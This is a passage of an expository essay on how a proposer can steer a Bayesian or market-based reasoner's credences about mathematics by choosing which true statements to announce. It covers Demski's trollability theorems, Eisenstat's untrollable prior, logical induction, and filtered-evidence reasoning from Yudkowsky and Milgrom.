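Starting from even odds, the credence in x falls at least this fast:

| Theorems announced | Odds of x, at most | Credence in x, at most |
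|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 to 2 | 33.3% |
| 2 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 5 | 1 to 32 | 3.0% |
| 10 | 1 to 1,024 | 0.1% |

To raise the credence instead, the proposer applies the same trick to not-x. It finds a theorem t whose probability given not-x is at most ½ and announces "not-x implies t", which at least doubles the odds of x. Demski writes this announcement as "c implies x", where c is refutable, and the two forms are equivalent if c is the negation of t. Twenty such announcements are enough to raise the odds of x from 1:1,024 to 1,024:1.

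Steering a Bayesian verifier may take little skill. Suppose the verifier hasn't calculated any of the digits from the previous section, gives the twin prime conjecture even odds, and sees no connection between the two. The proposer announces, "If the twin prime conjecture is true, then the sixth decimal digit of √101 is 5." This is true, and because the verifier gave a 5 only one chance in ten, it cuts the odds of the conjecture to 1 to 10. Similar announcements about √102 and √103, whose sixth digits are 4 and 1, cut them to 1 to 1,000. The verifier is now almost certain that there are only finitely many twin primes. If each announcement had begun "If the twin prime conjecture is false", the verifier would have become almost certain of the opposite.

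### Why the update goes wrong

If the proposer had announced the digit of √101, the odds of the conjecture would not have moved, because the verifier would have discarded nine tenths of the probability it gave to the conjecture and nine tenths of the probability it gave to its being false. The proposer gains by announcing only "x implies t", which is weaker than t. In the sums of the previous section the proposer withheld whole facts, but here it can withhold part of a single fact.

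A verifier that read the proof of "x implies t" might well notice that the proof establishes t without using x. It would then also learn t, and in the digit example its odds would return to where they started. The verifier in Demski's model lacks this defence because it updates only on the announced statement. The defence would not help against every announcement. Demski chose a theorem for t to simplify the argument, but the underlying idea is that any statement has consequences the verifier hasn't yet recognized, and learning that one of them is implausible should count against the statement.

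One real case involves the axiom of choice, which says that, given any collection of non-empty sets, one can pick a member from each. This harmless-sounding axiom implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, which says that one can divide a solid ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Demski notes that learning this may reasonably reduce someone's belief in the axiom. Reading the proof closely would not undo the update, because the proof really does use the axiom.

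The verifier also gains little by limiting how many announcements it will hear. If ten successive announcements, based on the theorems t₁ to t₁₀, would each at least halve the odds, the proposer can instead announce the single theorem "x implies t₁ and t₂ and … and t₁₀", which cuts the odds by the same factor of at least 1,024.

### Updating on the existence of a proof

Theorem 3 is about a verifier that updates on the theorem it is shown. Demski originally worked on a verifier that updates instead on the fact that the theorem has a proof.

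*The two-update problem, part 2* describes the motivating difficulty. When a reasoner with imperfect credences about mathematics sees a proof, the sensible way to improve those credences is generally not a Bayesian update. But an agent that expects to depart from Bayes' rule also expects to do worse by its own standards. As Demski explains in *Is logic epistemically appropriate?* (2016), such an agent would tend to rewrite itself to follow Bayes' rule, losing whatever good mathematical judgement the departure had provided.

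Demski's *Naturalistic Logical Updates* tried to use one Bayesian update for both purposes. The verifier accepts that whatever Peano arithmetic proves is true, so when it learns that t is provable, it comes to believe t. This treats all sources of proof alike, so results from another computer count as much as those from the verifier's own theorem prover if both run the same logic.

A simple procedure generates suitable credences by drawing statements at random and keeping each one that is consistent with those already kept. It judges consistency by GLS, a logic of provability that includes the principle above. The credence in a statement is the chance that the procedure eventually keeps it. A program can calculate that chance to any accuracy because GLS, unlike Peano arithmetic, has an algorithm that always determines whether one statement follows from others. Demski left open whether these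 credences would converge as the verifier learned more theorems.

A version of the halving trick still works (Demski's Theorem 1). The proposer targets the statement "x is not refutable". By an argument like the one above, there is a theorem y such that, conditional on x not being refutable, the verifier's credence that y is not refutable is at most ½. The proposer announces that "x implies y" is provable. If y were refutable, x would be too, so the verifier must discard every case in which y is refutable but x is not. Those cases hold at least half of the probability it had given to "x is not refutable". It discards none of the probability it had given to "x is refutable", because a refutation of x already yields a proof that x implies anything. The odds that x is not refutable therefore fall by at least half.

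The verifier believes that refutable statements are false, so its credence in x cannot exceed its credence that x is not refutable. Enough halvings push both towards 0. To raise the credence in x, the proposer lowers the credence in not-x in the same way. This requires the verifier to be unsure whether x is provable, whereas Theorem 3 requires only that it be unsure of x. Updating on provability therefore narrows the proposer's options slightly.

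Theorem 2 shows that these credences can swing forever. For some undecidable statements, the verifier will never rule out either a proof or a refutation, however many theorems it learns. If it eventually ruled out one or the other for every statement, a program could separate theorems from refutable statements by checking which was ruled out first. The proposer takes a growing list of these undecidable statements and repeatedly drives the credence in each one down and then up, going further each time.

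The proposer can insert its announcements into any other sequence of theorems, so the verifier may eventually see everything an honest teacher would have shown it and still have some credences that never settle. Controlling the order is enough to cause this, so the proposer doesn't need to hide any theorem permanently.

Demski later concluded that the case for this design was weaker than it had looked. *Questioning GLS-coherence* (2016) distinguishes two ways an agent can endorse its future beliefs. Its conditional credences might already match the credences its future self will adopt on seeing a proof, or it might only expect its future self to make good plans. An agent can trust its future self's judgement without predicting its conclusions, much as people trust an expert. An agent that wants only good plans does not need to respond to proofs with a Bayesian update.

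### Statements that will be settled later

Demski points out that the trick also works on statements that someone will later prove or refute. Step 1 requires only that the verifier be unsure of x, whether or not x is undecidable. Demski is responding to the objection that beliefs about undecidable statements don't matter because no proof will ever show them to be wrong.

Suppose x is a theorem and the proposer has pushed the verifier's credence in x down to 1 in 1,025 (odds of 1 to 1,024). If the verifier bets according to its credences, it will risk $1,000 to win $1 by betting against x. When the proof arrives, its credence rises to 1 and it loses the $1,000. The proposer can push the credence arbitrarily close to 0 before the proof arrives, because it can always make another ten announcements.

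The verifier won't learn from such episodes to expect them. If each announcement exactly halves or doubles the odds, twenty announcements can raise the odds of x from 1:1,024 to 1,024:1. Before hearing those twenty, the verifier gives only a 1 in 1,024 chance that they are all true, and it considers every further full swing just as unlikely in advance. Yet all the announcements are theorems, so the proposer can produce a swing whenever it wants. In *Is logic epistemically appropriate?* Demski traces this to the verifier assigning probability zero to the way mathematics actually is. However long the proposer continues, the verifier regards it as "extraordinarily lucky".

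### How hard is it to find the right theorems?

A proposer that can run the verifier's program can always find a suitable t. It lists theorems one by one, calculates P(t | x) for each, and stops at the first for which this is at most ½. The search will end, but it may take a very long time, and a proposer with a slower computer than the verifier's might make little progress.

Demski therefore hoped that a successful troll might need more computing power than its target. If so, a designer could protect a verifier by giving it more computing power than the theorem prover that supplies it. Demski had no proof of this and thought it unlikely.

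A follow-up, *You can't beat a troll by predicting it* (2016), gives a strong reason to abandon the hope. The proposer can use theorems that don't each halve the odds, as long as together they can bring the odds arbitrarily close to 0. For example, if successive announcements multiply the odds by 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, the product after n announcements is 1/(n + 1), which goes to 0. By contrast, the factors 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on approach 1 so quickly that together they never reduce the odds by more than half.

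Demski sketches a proof that an unselective proposer always achieves the unlimited kind of effect. This proposer goes through all the theorems in a fixed order, announcing "x implies y₁", "x implies y₂" and so on. Demski gives the argument for verifiers that update on provability, but it is easier to follow for those that update on the theorems themselves. Multiplying all the factors gives the verifier's credence, assuming x, that every theorem of Peano arithmetic is true. If this credence were above zero, someone could use the verifier's program and coin flips to label every statement true or false at random, with some chance that the labels never contradict each other and make every theorem true.

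Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare proved that any program has zero chance of doing that, however it uses its coin flips. Bienvenu and Porter (2014), in *Deep $\Pi^0_1$ Classes*, give a proof that also uses halving. They construct a program that must answer a block of yes-or-no questions about its own outputs, and they consider all possible random guessers together. Whenever the guessers give a combined probability of at least 2⁻ᵏ to answers that are still correct, the program picks an unanswered question. At least half of that probability is on one of the two answers, and the program gives the other. Each such step makes at least 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹ of the guessers' probability wrong, so there can be at most 2ᵏ⁺¹ steps, and the block contains enough questions for all of them. The guessers' chance of getting the whole block right is therefore at most 2⁻ᵏ, and increasing k makes this as small as one likes.

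The unselective proposer needs no knowledge of the verifier and can generate its list by a simple, predictable routine. The verifier would still be vulnerable even if it had far more computing power and recognized the routine at once. An announcement it fully expects does not change its credences, but Demski's argument shows that its expectations cannot approach certainty fast enough to limit the total effect. Only a verifier with uncomputable or incoherent credences could predict the list well enough to do so.

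The argument does not establish how long this takes. A verifier with good arithmetic may already be almost certain of the first billion theorems on the list, so announcing them would hardly change its beliefs. The unselective proposer succeeds in the limit, but that may be of no practical use to it. A proposer with limited time still has to find theorems that surprise the verifier, which is harder when the verifier does more of its own calculation. For example, announcing the sixth digit of √101 would not sway a verifier that had already calculated it.

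### Misleading oneself

Extra computing power blocks a proposer if the verifier has already proved each theorem by the time the proposer announces it. But then the verifier has chosen the order in which to prove things, and that order can be just as misleading. If the verifier stays ahead by guessing what the proposer will show next and proving it first, it steers itself as the proposer would have.

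Demski regards this as the more serious problem. The proof uses a deliberate troll, but a theorem prover inside the verifier could have the same effect if it happened to work in a bad order. Such an order can be quite ordinary. A mathematician who doubts x may spend years deriving its consequences, and each implausible one will seem to justify the doubt. Exploring not-x might have turned up just as many. Denying the axiom of choice, for example, means accepting that for some collection of non-empty sets, one cannot pick a member from each, even in principle. Someone who thought only about that consequence might come to believe the axiom as firmly as someone who thought only about the Banach–Tarski paradox would come to doubt it.

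An obvious precaution is to follow each proof of "x implies t" with a check of whether not-x also implies t. This defeats the digit trick, because the two results together amount to t. Credences may still not settle, since t itself may be more surprising given x than given not-x, and many such theorems may come in a row. Demski asked whether there are principles for choosing what to prove next that would prevent a reasoner from misleading itself, and in 2016 did not know of any order of proofs that would make these credences converge. Sam Eisenstat found a solution, which Demski published in *An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018). It changes what the verifier takes itself to have learned when it sees a proof, not the order of the proofs.

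## Which ways of assigning probabilities to mathematics resist this?

Eisenstat's verifier is still a Bayesian, and a program can calculate its credences to any accuracy. It escapes the halving trick of *All Mathematicians are Trollable* because, when a proposer announces the statement φ, it updates on "the nth announcement was φ" rather than just on φ. Here n is the announcement's position in the sequence. To give that fact a probability, the verifier needs beliefs about the order in which the proposer will announce truths. *An Untrollable Mathematician* constructs those beliefs first and derives the credences in mathematical statements from them.

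### Drawing statements from a fixed distribution

Let μ be a probability distribution that gives every statement of arithmetic some positive probability. The verifier assumes that announcements arise in the following way:

1. Nature draws a statement at random from μ.
2. If the statement contradicts earlier announcements, nature discards it and draws again. Otherwise nature announces it.
3. Nature repeats this forever.

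Here "contradicts" covers only contradictions that follow from the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". A program can find these by trying every combination of true and false, whereas no program can detect every contradiction provable in arithmetic.

The verifier's credence in φ is the chance that φ appears in the sequence. Either φ or not-φ is certain to appear eventually, so this is the chance that φ appears first. After each announcement, the drawing starts afresh with the same μ. The announcement changes only which draws are still allowed and what they imply. Demski had used the same random draws in an earlier prior, and Eisenstat's idea was to treat their order as the order of the announcements.

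Suppose the announcements so far have not settled φ either way. The next statement is then φ with probability at least μ(φ), because discarding contradictory draws can only increase the share of those that remain. The credence in φ is therefore at least μ(φ). The same reasoning applies to not-φ, which gives

μ(φ) ≤ credence in φ ≤ 1 − μ(not-φ).

These bounds hold after every announcement, whatever the proposer chooses, until the announcements settle φ and the credence becomes 1 or 0.

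The bounds also explain why a program can calculate the credence. If μ(φ) and μ(not-φ) are both 0.001, each draw has at least a 0.2 per cent chance of ending the race. After 2,300 draws, the chance that the race is undecided is at most about 1 per cent, so a program that follows the possible draws that far can be wrong by at most about 1 percentage point.

### The halving trick against this verifier

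A simplified example, not from Demski's post, shows what happens to the trick. Let μ give probability 0.001 to each of the statements x and t₁ to t₄₉₉, and to each of their negations. These 1,000 probabilities add up to 1, so the example ignores the tiny amounts that μ must give to everything else, including implications. All the t's are theorems, but the verifier doesn't know this and starts with credence ½ in each of them and in x.

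The proposer announces "x implies t₁". Updating on this statement alone would halve the odds of x, as before, and take the credence to ⅓. Eisenstat's verifier instead considers the four draws that matter to the race, which are equally likely. Drawing x makes x win. Drawing not-x or not-t₁ makes x lose, because x implies t₁ and so not-t₁ rules out x. Drawing t₁ leaves x and not-x evenly matched. The credence in x is therefore ¼ + ¼ × ½, or ⅜.

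After k such announcements, the verifier that updates on the bare statements has a credence of 1/(2ᵏ + 1), while Eisenstat's has (1 − 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹)/(k + 1).

| Implications announced | Credence in x, updating on the statement | Credence in x, updating on the nth announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 33.3% | 37.5% |
| 2 | 20% | 29.2% |
| 5 | 3.0% | 16.4% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.1% |
| 499 | about 10⁻¹⁵⁰ | 0.2% |

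In the race, each implication only adds one more draw that makes x lose. The probabilities in μ add up to 1, so these draws can never reduce x's share below 0.001.

### Why the credences settle

The proof that the credences converge uses the same race. The slightly simpler version below comes from a comment on Demski's post.

Let ε be a small tolerance and φ a statement that the announcements never settle. Let Φ be a finite set of statements that contains φ and not-φ, and has so much of the probability in μ that, with probability above 1 − ε/2, random draws will reach φ before anything outside Φ. It is enough for the statements outside Φ to have a total probability below μ(φ) × ε/2. If μ(φ) is 0.001 and ε is 1 per cent, a total below five millionths is enough.

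If Φ contains m statements, there are 2ᵐ ways of labelling them true or false. Announcements may rule out some labellings but can never restore one, so after some point they rule out no more. From then on, any race that stays within Φ has the same result whatever the proposer announces. A later announcement can affect the result only if a draw from outside Φ comes first, which has probability below ε/2. The credence in φ therefore stays within ε of a fixed value, and since ε can be as small as one likes, the credence converges.

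The proof also implies a limit on the number of large swings. Each change larger than ε requires the announcements to rule out another combination, so there must be fewer than 2ᵐ such changes. That limit may be enormous, but it is finite, whereas the proposer in the previous section could cause large swings forever.

If two proposers eventually announce the same statements in different orders, the verifier's credences approach the same limit, because both proposers eventually rule out the same combinations. If they announce every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the limit gives 1 to every theorem and 0 to every refutable statement. Undecidable statements get credences that obey the laws of probability.

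### What the bounds leave open

The protection is weak for any particular statement. If μ(φ) and μ(not-φ) are both 0.001, the credence may still move anywhere between 0.001 and 0.999 before φ is settled. This range follows from the bounds, though Demski's post does not discuss it. The example comes close to both ends, since announcing all 499 implications from x lowers the credence in x to 0.002, while announcing the implications from not-x ("not-x implies t₁" and so on) raises it to 0.998.

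Most statements have even less protection. At most 1,000 statements can have a probability of 0.001 or more under μ, because the total is 1. Similarly, only finitely many statements can meet any given positive floor, however small. A designer could give a few important conjectures large probabilities, but would have to choose them in advance and take the probability from other statements.

The convergence theorem also doesn't prevent a proposer from permanently withholding theorems to choose where the verifier's credences converge. This too is an inference from the theorem, under which the limit depends on which statements the proposer eventually announces. Suppose the proposer in the example announces the 499 implications from x and then only irrelevant truths. The credence in x settles at 0.002. If the proposer announces the implications from not-x instead, it settles at 0.998. In either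 case, later announcing the t's themselves would return it to ½.

### A verifier that hardly learns

In *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* (2020), Demski criticizes the construction for a different reason, writing that "Sam's prior is dumb" because it can't infer hidden rules from data that fit them. If some law governs the announcements, the verifier expects nature to announce the law itself sooner or later. Until then, its credences move only a little.

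The same example can show how little Eisenstat's verifier learns. Let x be a general law and let the t's be 499 of its cases. The proposer announces that the law implies each case, then confirms 498 of them. Most people would be confident about the last one, but the verifier gives it a credence of 62.5 per cent, up from about 50 per cent at the start. Only four draws still matter. Drawing the law or the last case makes that case true, drawing the case's negation makes it false, and drawing the law's negation leaves it at even odds. The 498 confirmations have stopped some draws from counting against the law, but they haven't made the law any more likely to be drawn.

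Demski suspects that this sluggishness keeps the prior computable. Whether a richer prior of the same kind could exist depends on how much the verifier can compute.

Soon after Eisenstat's result, *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* (Appel, 2018) proposed a version that learns patterns. It adds a pool of randomly chosen programs, each of which accepts or rejects lists of statements within a time limit. A program stays in the pool only if it accepts the list of announcements so far. When the procedure draws a statement φ, it runs each program on that list with φ added and again with not-φ added. It removes any program that rejects both lists or runs out of time. The programs that accept only one of the two lists determine the odds of a coin flip between φ and not-φ, and the procedure removes those that accepted only the losing statement's list. Over time, programs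 that describe a real pattern should outlast their rivals.

Appel offers only informal arguments that this works, and a later note under the post identifies a problem. A program may describe a true constraint but reach a list where adding either φ or not-φ would violate it. The procedure then removes the program, so the verifier becomes nearly certain that the constraint will stop holding at some point. Appel proposes allowing the procedure to stop before it reaches φ or not-φ, and rescaling the two credences to add up to 1. Appel reports that a program could still calculate the rescaled credences to any accuracy, but the note does not include the proof. The post also does not prove that a proposer cannot steer the new verifier. Eisenstat's argument for a lower bound no longer applies, because it relied on φ always keeping its share of the draws, and surviving programs in Appel's version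 can heavily bias the coin against φ.

### Prices that no efficient trader can beat

Logical induction, the main alternative, is older than Eisenstat's prior and does not use Bayesian updating. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) treats credences as prices. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so a verifier with a credence of 0.7 in φ on a given day will buy or sell shares in φ for 70 cents each that day. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, still presents this as one answer to the problem of logical uncertainty.

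Each day, a program called the deductive process publishes a finite list of theorems that includes everything from the day before. On day n, for example, it might list all theorems of Peano arithmetic with proofs of at most n characters. Traders watch the prices and place orders. A trader counts as efficient if the time it takes to compute its strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

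Suppose the market always priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents. A trader could buy one share every day. Once the deductive process listed the statement, each share would be worth $1, so the trader would have risked only a limited amount and would make 50 cents a day forever. Garrabrant and colleagues say that a trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. To calculate gains and losses, they value the trader's shares under every assignment of true and false that the theorems listed so far allow. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits.

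Valuing shares in this way gives sensible prices even to statements that nobody can prove or refute. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that a market that paid only on proof would measure provability instead. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, the theory proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, spending $5. Once the deductive process lists "φ or ψ", the shares are worth at least $10 in every case consistent with the list, although neither φ nor ψ will ever appear on it. A logical inductor's prices therefore can't stay that low.

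It isn't obvious that such prices exist, because the prices and the trades depend on each other. For example, the sentence "I am true if and only if my price today is below 50 cents" would let a trader profit at any price by buying below 50 cents and selling at 50 cents or more. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this by requiring orders to change continuously with prices. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another must then do neither at some price in between. Their algorithm combines more and more traders into a single trader and looks each day for prices at which that trader has nothing to gain.

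### What happens to a troll in the market

Suppose a proposer could push the price of some statement below 40 cents and back above 60 cents infinitely often. A trader could buy a share on each fall and sell it on each rise, gaining at least 20 cents each time and never holding more than one share. Its profits would have no limit, which contradicts the definition of a logical inductor, so every price converges. The actual proof uses the same idea with a trader that changes its orders gradually.

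The proposer may choose the order of the theorems, as long as a program generates the list and the list eventually includes enough theorems to imply the rest. The program may search for the most misleading order. In the limit, theorems have price 1, refutable statements have price 0, and the prices of undecidable statements obey the laws of probability. Unlike Eisenstat's theorem, these results do not establish that two orders lead to the same prices for undecidable statements.

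Logical inductors also learn patterns that Eisenstat's verifier would miss. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no proof covers all inputs at once. For large enough n, the market prices "the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2" near $1 by day n, even if running the program on n would take far longer. More generally, if an efficient method generates a series of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1, however long the proofs are. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

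The same kind of learning gives some defence against a trick that the proposer repeats on new statements. Suppose the proposer has an efficiently generated series of statements, each of whose prices will sooner or later reach at least 90 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues' affine preemptive learning theorem implies that the price of the nth statement on day n must approach 90 cents or more. If it kept falling well short, a trader could buy early and sell at the later high. So if the proposer drives down the price of one statement after another and each price later recovers, the nth price on day n will eventually stop falling far below 90 cents. The Bayesian verifier of the previous section, by contrast, kept treating each new swing as an extraordinary coincidence.

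### No guarantee on any particular day

These are all statements about the long run. The definition of a logical inductor allows efficient traders to make any finite profit, so it can't rule out any finite number of bad prices. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if every price is set to 0 on the 23rd day. So there is no general bound on how far a proposer can move a credence by a given date.

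"Logical Induction" proves a lower bound on prices, but only in the limit. If φ is not refutable, its limiting price is at least C × 2^(−κ(φ)), where C is a positive constant and κ(φ) is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that prints φ. This bound protects simple statements more than complicated ones, much as Eisenstat's prior gives more protection to statements with large μ. But Eisenstat's bound holds after every announcement, so it gives at least some protection to a verifier that has to act before the limit.

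A verifier can't solve the problem by calculating how long to wait, either. Suppose a program could name, for each statement, a day after which the statement's price would stay within a quarter of its limit. The verifier could then run the market until that day and answer "yes" if the price was above ½ and "no" otherwise. It would answer "yes" to every theorem and "no" to every refutable statement, which no program can do. The same argument applies to Eisenstat's prior when the proposer eventually announces every theorem.

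No program can therefore compute the limiting credences, although a program can compute the credences at each stage. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, find a similar obstacle for probabilities over any language rich enough to express arithmetic. Several natural proposals lead to probabilities that can't be defined in arithmetic, and the most natural way of weakening those proposals gives probabilities that can be defined in arithmetic but that no program can compute. Eisenstat's prior and logical induction remain computable because they require full coherence only in the limit.

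Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm theoretically interesting but impractical, partly because it wastes computing power. It also isn't a direct replacement for the heuristic estimators discussed earlier. Christiano and colleagues explain that a logical inductor reasons inductively, giving more weight to methods that have predicted well so far, whereas they want an estimator that works out its answer from the heuristic arguments it receives. The market receives proved statements, and someone with a good but inconclusive argument has no way to submit it.

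### Theorems that never appear

A proposer who permanently withholds theorems can mislead a logical inductor too. This follows from the definitions, although Garrabrant and colleagues concentrate on lists that eventually include every theorem. An incomplete list is still complete for a smaller theory whose axioms are the statements the proposer shows. The inductor's prices still converge to coherent probabilities, but only as beliefs about that smaller theory.

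If a withheld theorem doesn't follow from the statements on the list, it is priced like any other undecidable statement. Its limiting price will be strictly between $0 and $1, and may be very low. A trader who knew the theorem was true could not force the price up to $1, because that would require buying shares indefinitely. The list never rules out that the theorem is false, and in that case the trader's losses would have no limit.

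Logical induction also drops the step on which Eisenstat's prior depends. Demski observes in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* that a logical inductor receives only a report that φ is true, with no information about who found it or how. Demski thinks it can still learn to respond well to selected reports, because a trader could profit from any systematic mistake. But the trader profits only if the deductive process eventually settles enough of the bets, and a proposer can prevent this by never releasing the relevant theorems.

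## What should a verifier infer from what it was not shown?

Eisenstat's verifier updates on the fact that someone announced a statement, not just on the statement, which limits what a troll can do. The same idea applies to evidence of any kind. Every proposer follows some selection rule, a procedure for deciding what to show and what to withhold. True evidence is filtered if the rule that selected it depends on its content. A Bayesian verifier should therefore condition on "the proposer showed me E", which may support a very different conclusion from E alone.

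### Conditioning on the choice to speak

Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, imagines a clever arguer hired to sell a box that may or may not contain a diamond. The arguer cannot lie but can omit facts. They point out that the box has a blue stamp, and boxes with diamonds are more likely than empty boxes to have one. A buyer who raises their credence for every such sign will end up believing whatever the arguer wants, if there are enough signs to choose from.

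Yudkowsky also gives a simpler example. A coin is biased 2 to 1 towards heads or 2 to 1 towards tails, and the two cases are equally likely. Someone flips it ten times and reports that flips 4, 6 and 9 came up heads. Each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, and each tail halves them. Yudkowsky's answer is that the listener's credence could end up almost anywhere, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to report. Here are four possible rules:

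| Selection rule | What the listener learns | Credence that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|---|
| Choose flips 4, 6 and 9 before looking | three heads in three flips | 88.9% |
| Name three heads at random if there are at least three | at least three heads in ten flips | 58.7% |
| Name heads in order and stop at the third | three heads and six tails in the first nine flips | 11.1% |
| Name every head | three heads and seven tails | 5.9% |

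Bayes' rule accounts for the differences. The odds of a hypothesis H should change by the ratio of P(proposer shows E | H) to P(proposer shows E | not-H), and each of these probabilities has two parts:

P(proposer shows E | H) = P(E | H) × P(proposer shows E | E and H).

A verifier that updates on E alone ignores how likely the speaker was to show only E. That does no harm if this probability is the same whether or not H is true, as it is when the speaker chooses the flips before looking. But if the speaker names every head and names only flips 4, 6 and 9, the other seven were tails, which is 128 times less likely with a coin that favours heads. The three heads multiply the odds by 8 and the seven tails divide them by 128, so even odds become 1 to 16.

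The Monty Hall problem, a puzzle based on a television game show, works the same way. A contestant chooses door 1 out of three, knowing that one of the rooms behind them contains $100,000 and the other two are empty. The host opens door 2, reveals an empty room, and offers a switch to door 3. Yudkowsky points out that the right choice depends on the host's rule:

- **The host always opens another door that leads to an empty room.** The contestant should switch. If the money is behind door 3, the host has to open door 2. If it is behind door 1, the host can open either of the others and, choosing at random, opens door 2 only half the time. Door 3 is therefore twice as likely as door 1.
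- **The host always opens door 2, whatever is behind it.** Doors 1 and 3 are equally likely.
- **The host opens a door only if the contestant has chosen correctly.** The contestant should stay with door 1.

The contestant sees the same empty room each time. People who insist the odds are even in the standard version have taken the empty room into account, but not the host's decision to reveal it.

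### When the arguer stops

A proposer's silence about a fact becomes informative only once the proposer has finished. Suppose the speaker in the coin example wants the listener to think the coin favours heads, and names every head, one at a time and in random order. While the speaker is still talking, the listener knows only that there are at least as many heads as the speaker has named. When the speaker stops, the listener knows all the other flips were tails.

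| Heads named so far | Credence while the speaker continues | Credence if the speaker stops there |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 58.7% | 5.9% |
| 4 | 69.0% | 20% |
| 5 | 81.2% | 50% |
| 6 | 91.1% | 80% |
| 7 | 96.6% | 94.1% |

In a comment under the essay, Yudkowsky describes the same pattern for the diamond. The buyer's credence starts at one half, rises with each point, then drops sharply when the arguer says "Therefore". Another commenter had proposed that the buyer should start with a low credence as soon as they know the arguer is biased. A third replied with the case of an arguer who is killed by lightning after one sentence. The buyer's credence should then still be close to one half, because the arguer didn't choose to stop.

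The buyer also needs to know whose side the arguer is on. One commenter points out that the owner of a rival box could pay someone to argue badly for this one. A buyer who treats a weak case as evidence against the box would then do what the rival wants.

Filtered evidence, such as the blue stamp, still counts. Yudkowsky warns against dismissing every unwelcome argument just because someone selected it. A person who cares enough to be annoyed by an argument probably already knows the best arguments for their own side, so hearing it gives them no reason to think their side has more. Selected arguments are most dangerous to someone who is new to a question and has heard only one side.

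### Correcting the estimate of the digits

A verifier that knows how the proposer chose its arguments can learn from what the proposer failed to find. In an appendix to their 2022 paper, Christiano and colleagues point out that if someone chose an argument because it raises the estimate the most, the verifier should take into account that the search found nothing stronger. A heuristic estimator can't make this correction because it has no record of how the proposer chose its arguments.

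The sum of twenty square-root digits shows how much the correction can matter. The proposer raised the estimate to 109.5 by proving only the nine digits of 5 or more, which add up to 60. Suppose the verifier knows that the proposer has calculated every digit and shows all those of 5 or more. Each of the 11 unseen digits must then be between 0 and 4, so the verifier can expect them to average 2 and estimate the sum as 60 + 11 × 2 = 82. This is 4 more than the true sum of 78 because the unseen digits happen to be slightly lower than average for that range.

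The same reasoning works for any selection rule that treats each digit separately. If the proposer shows a digit of value d with probability s(d), the average value of an unseen digit is

m = Σ d × (1 − s(d)) / Σ (1 − s(d)),

where both sums run over d from 0 to 9. Values that the proposer would probably have shown count for less.

The verifier may not know how much the proposer has calculated. Let c be the chance that the proposer has calculated any given digit, and suppose it shows all the calculated digits that are 5 or more and no others. The average of an unseen digit is then m = (9 − 7c)/(2 − c). If c is ½, this average is 3.67 and the estimate is about 100.3. The estimate falls to 93 if c is ¾, and to 87 if c is 0.9.

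The verifier can get some idea of c from the number of digits it sees. A proposer who has calculated all twenty shows ten on average, while one who had an even chance of calculating each digit shows five. The first proposer is about six times as likely as the second to show nine. If the verifier starts out thinking the two equally likely, it should become about 86 per cent confident that the proposer has calculated all twenty, and its estimate should be about 85.

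Too much suspicion also causes errors. If the verifier assumes that the proposer has calculated everything when c is really ½, it will value each unseen digit at 2 instead of 3.67. The proposer leaves fifteen digits unseen on average, so the estimate will be 25 too low on average.

The correction also defeats the proposer who needed an estimate of 100 and got 102.5 by proving two 9s and an 8. If the verifier knows it is seeing the three highest digits, it can infer that the twenty digits include exactly two 9s and at least one 8. Given only that, the expected sum is about 91, so the verifier rejects the proposal.

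In longer sums, knowing the selection rule can remove almost all of the error. Suppose a proposer shows 1,000 positive terms from a sum of 10,000 terms, each +1 or −1. An estimator that treats the unseen terms as coin flips puts the sum at 1,000, which is ten standard deviations above zero. But nearly every such sum has about 5,000 positive terms, so a proposer who can search them all can almost always find 1,000 to show. A verifier that knows this learns almost nothing from the 1,000 terms and keeps its estimate close to zero. If the verifier knows that the proposer shows every positive term, it can calculate the sum exactly, because every unseen term must be −1.

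### How scepticism can force disclosure

So far the proposer's rule has been fixed, but a proposer who knows that the verifier corrects for selection may change the rule. If the verifier gives each unseen digit a value of 2, then hiding a 3 or a 4 lowers the estimate, and a proposer who wants a high estimate should show them. The unseen digits are then all 0, 1 or 2, with an average of 1, so once the verifier realizes this, the proposer should show any 2s as well. The process continues until the proposer has nothing left to hide:

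| Value the verifier gives each unseen digit | What the proposer shows | Resulting estimate | Estimate once the verifier corrects for this |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | digits of 5 or more | 109.5 | 82 |
| 2 | digits of 3 or more | 88 | 81 |
| 1 | digits of 2 or more | 82 | 79 |
| 0.5 | digits of 1 or more | 80 | 78 |

At the end, the verifier treats every unseen digit as 0, so the proposer can't do better than to show every digit above 0, which makes the estimate exactly right.

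Economists call this unravelling. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* describes a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and earns more commission the more the buyer buys. He can report each piece exactly, report it vaguely or conceal it, but whatever he reports must be true. For example, if the product scored 3, he could say that it scored at least 2.

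Milgrom shows that full disclosure is an equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone. The buyer assumes that the salesman withholds information only if it is very unfavourable, and the salesman's best response is to disclose everything. This requires that communication is free, that the buyer can detect any withholding, and that the buyer knows which data would be unfavourable. Milgrom calls one observation more favourable than another if it makes higher quality more likely whatever the buyer believed beforehand, in the sense that everyone who prefers higher quality would rather have the first observation.

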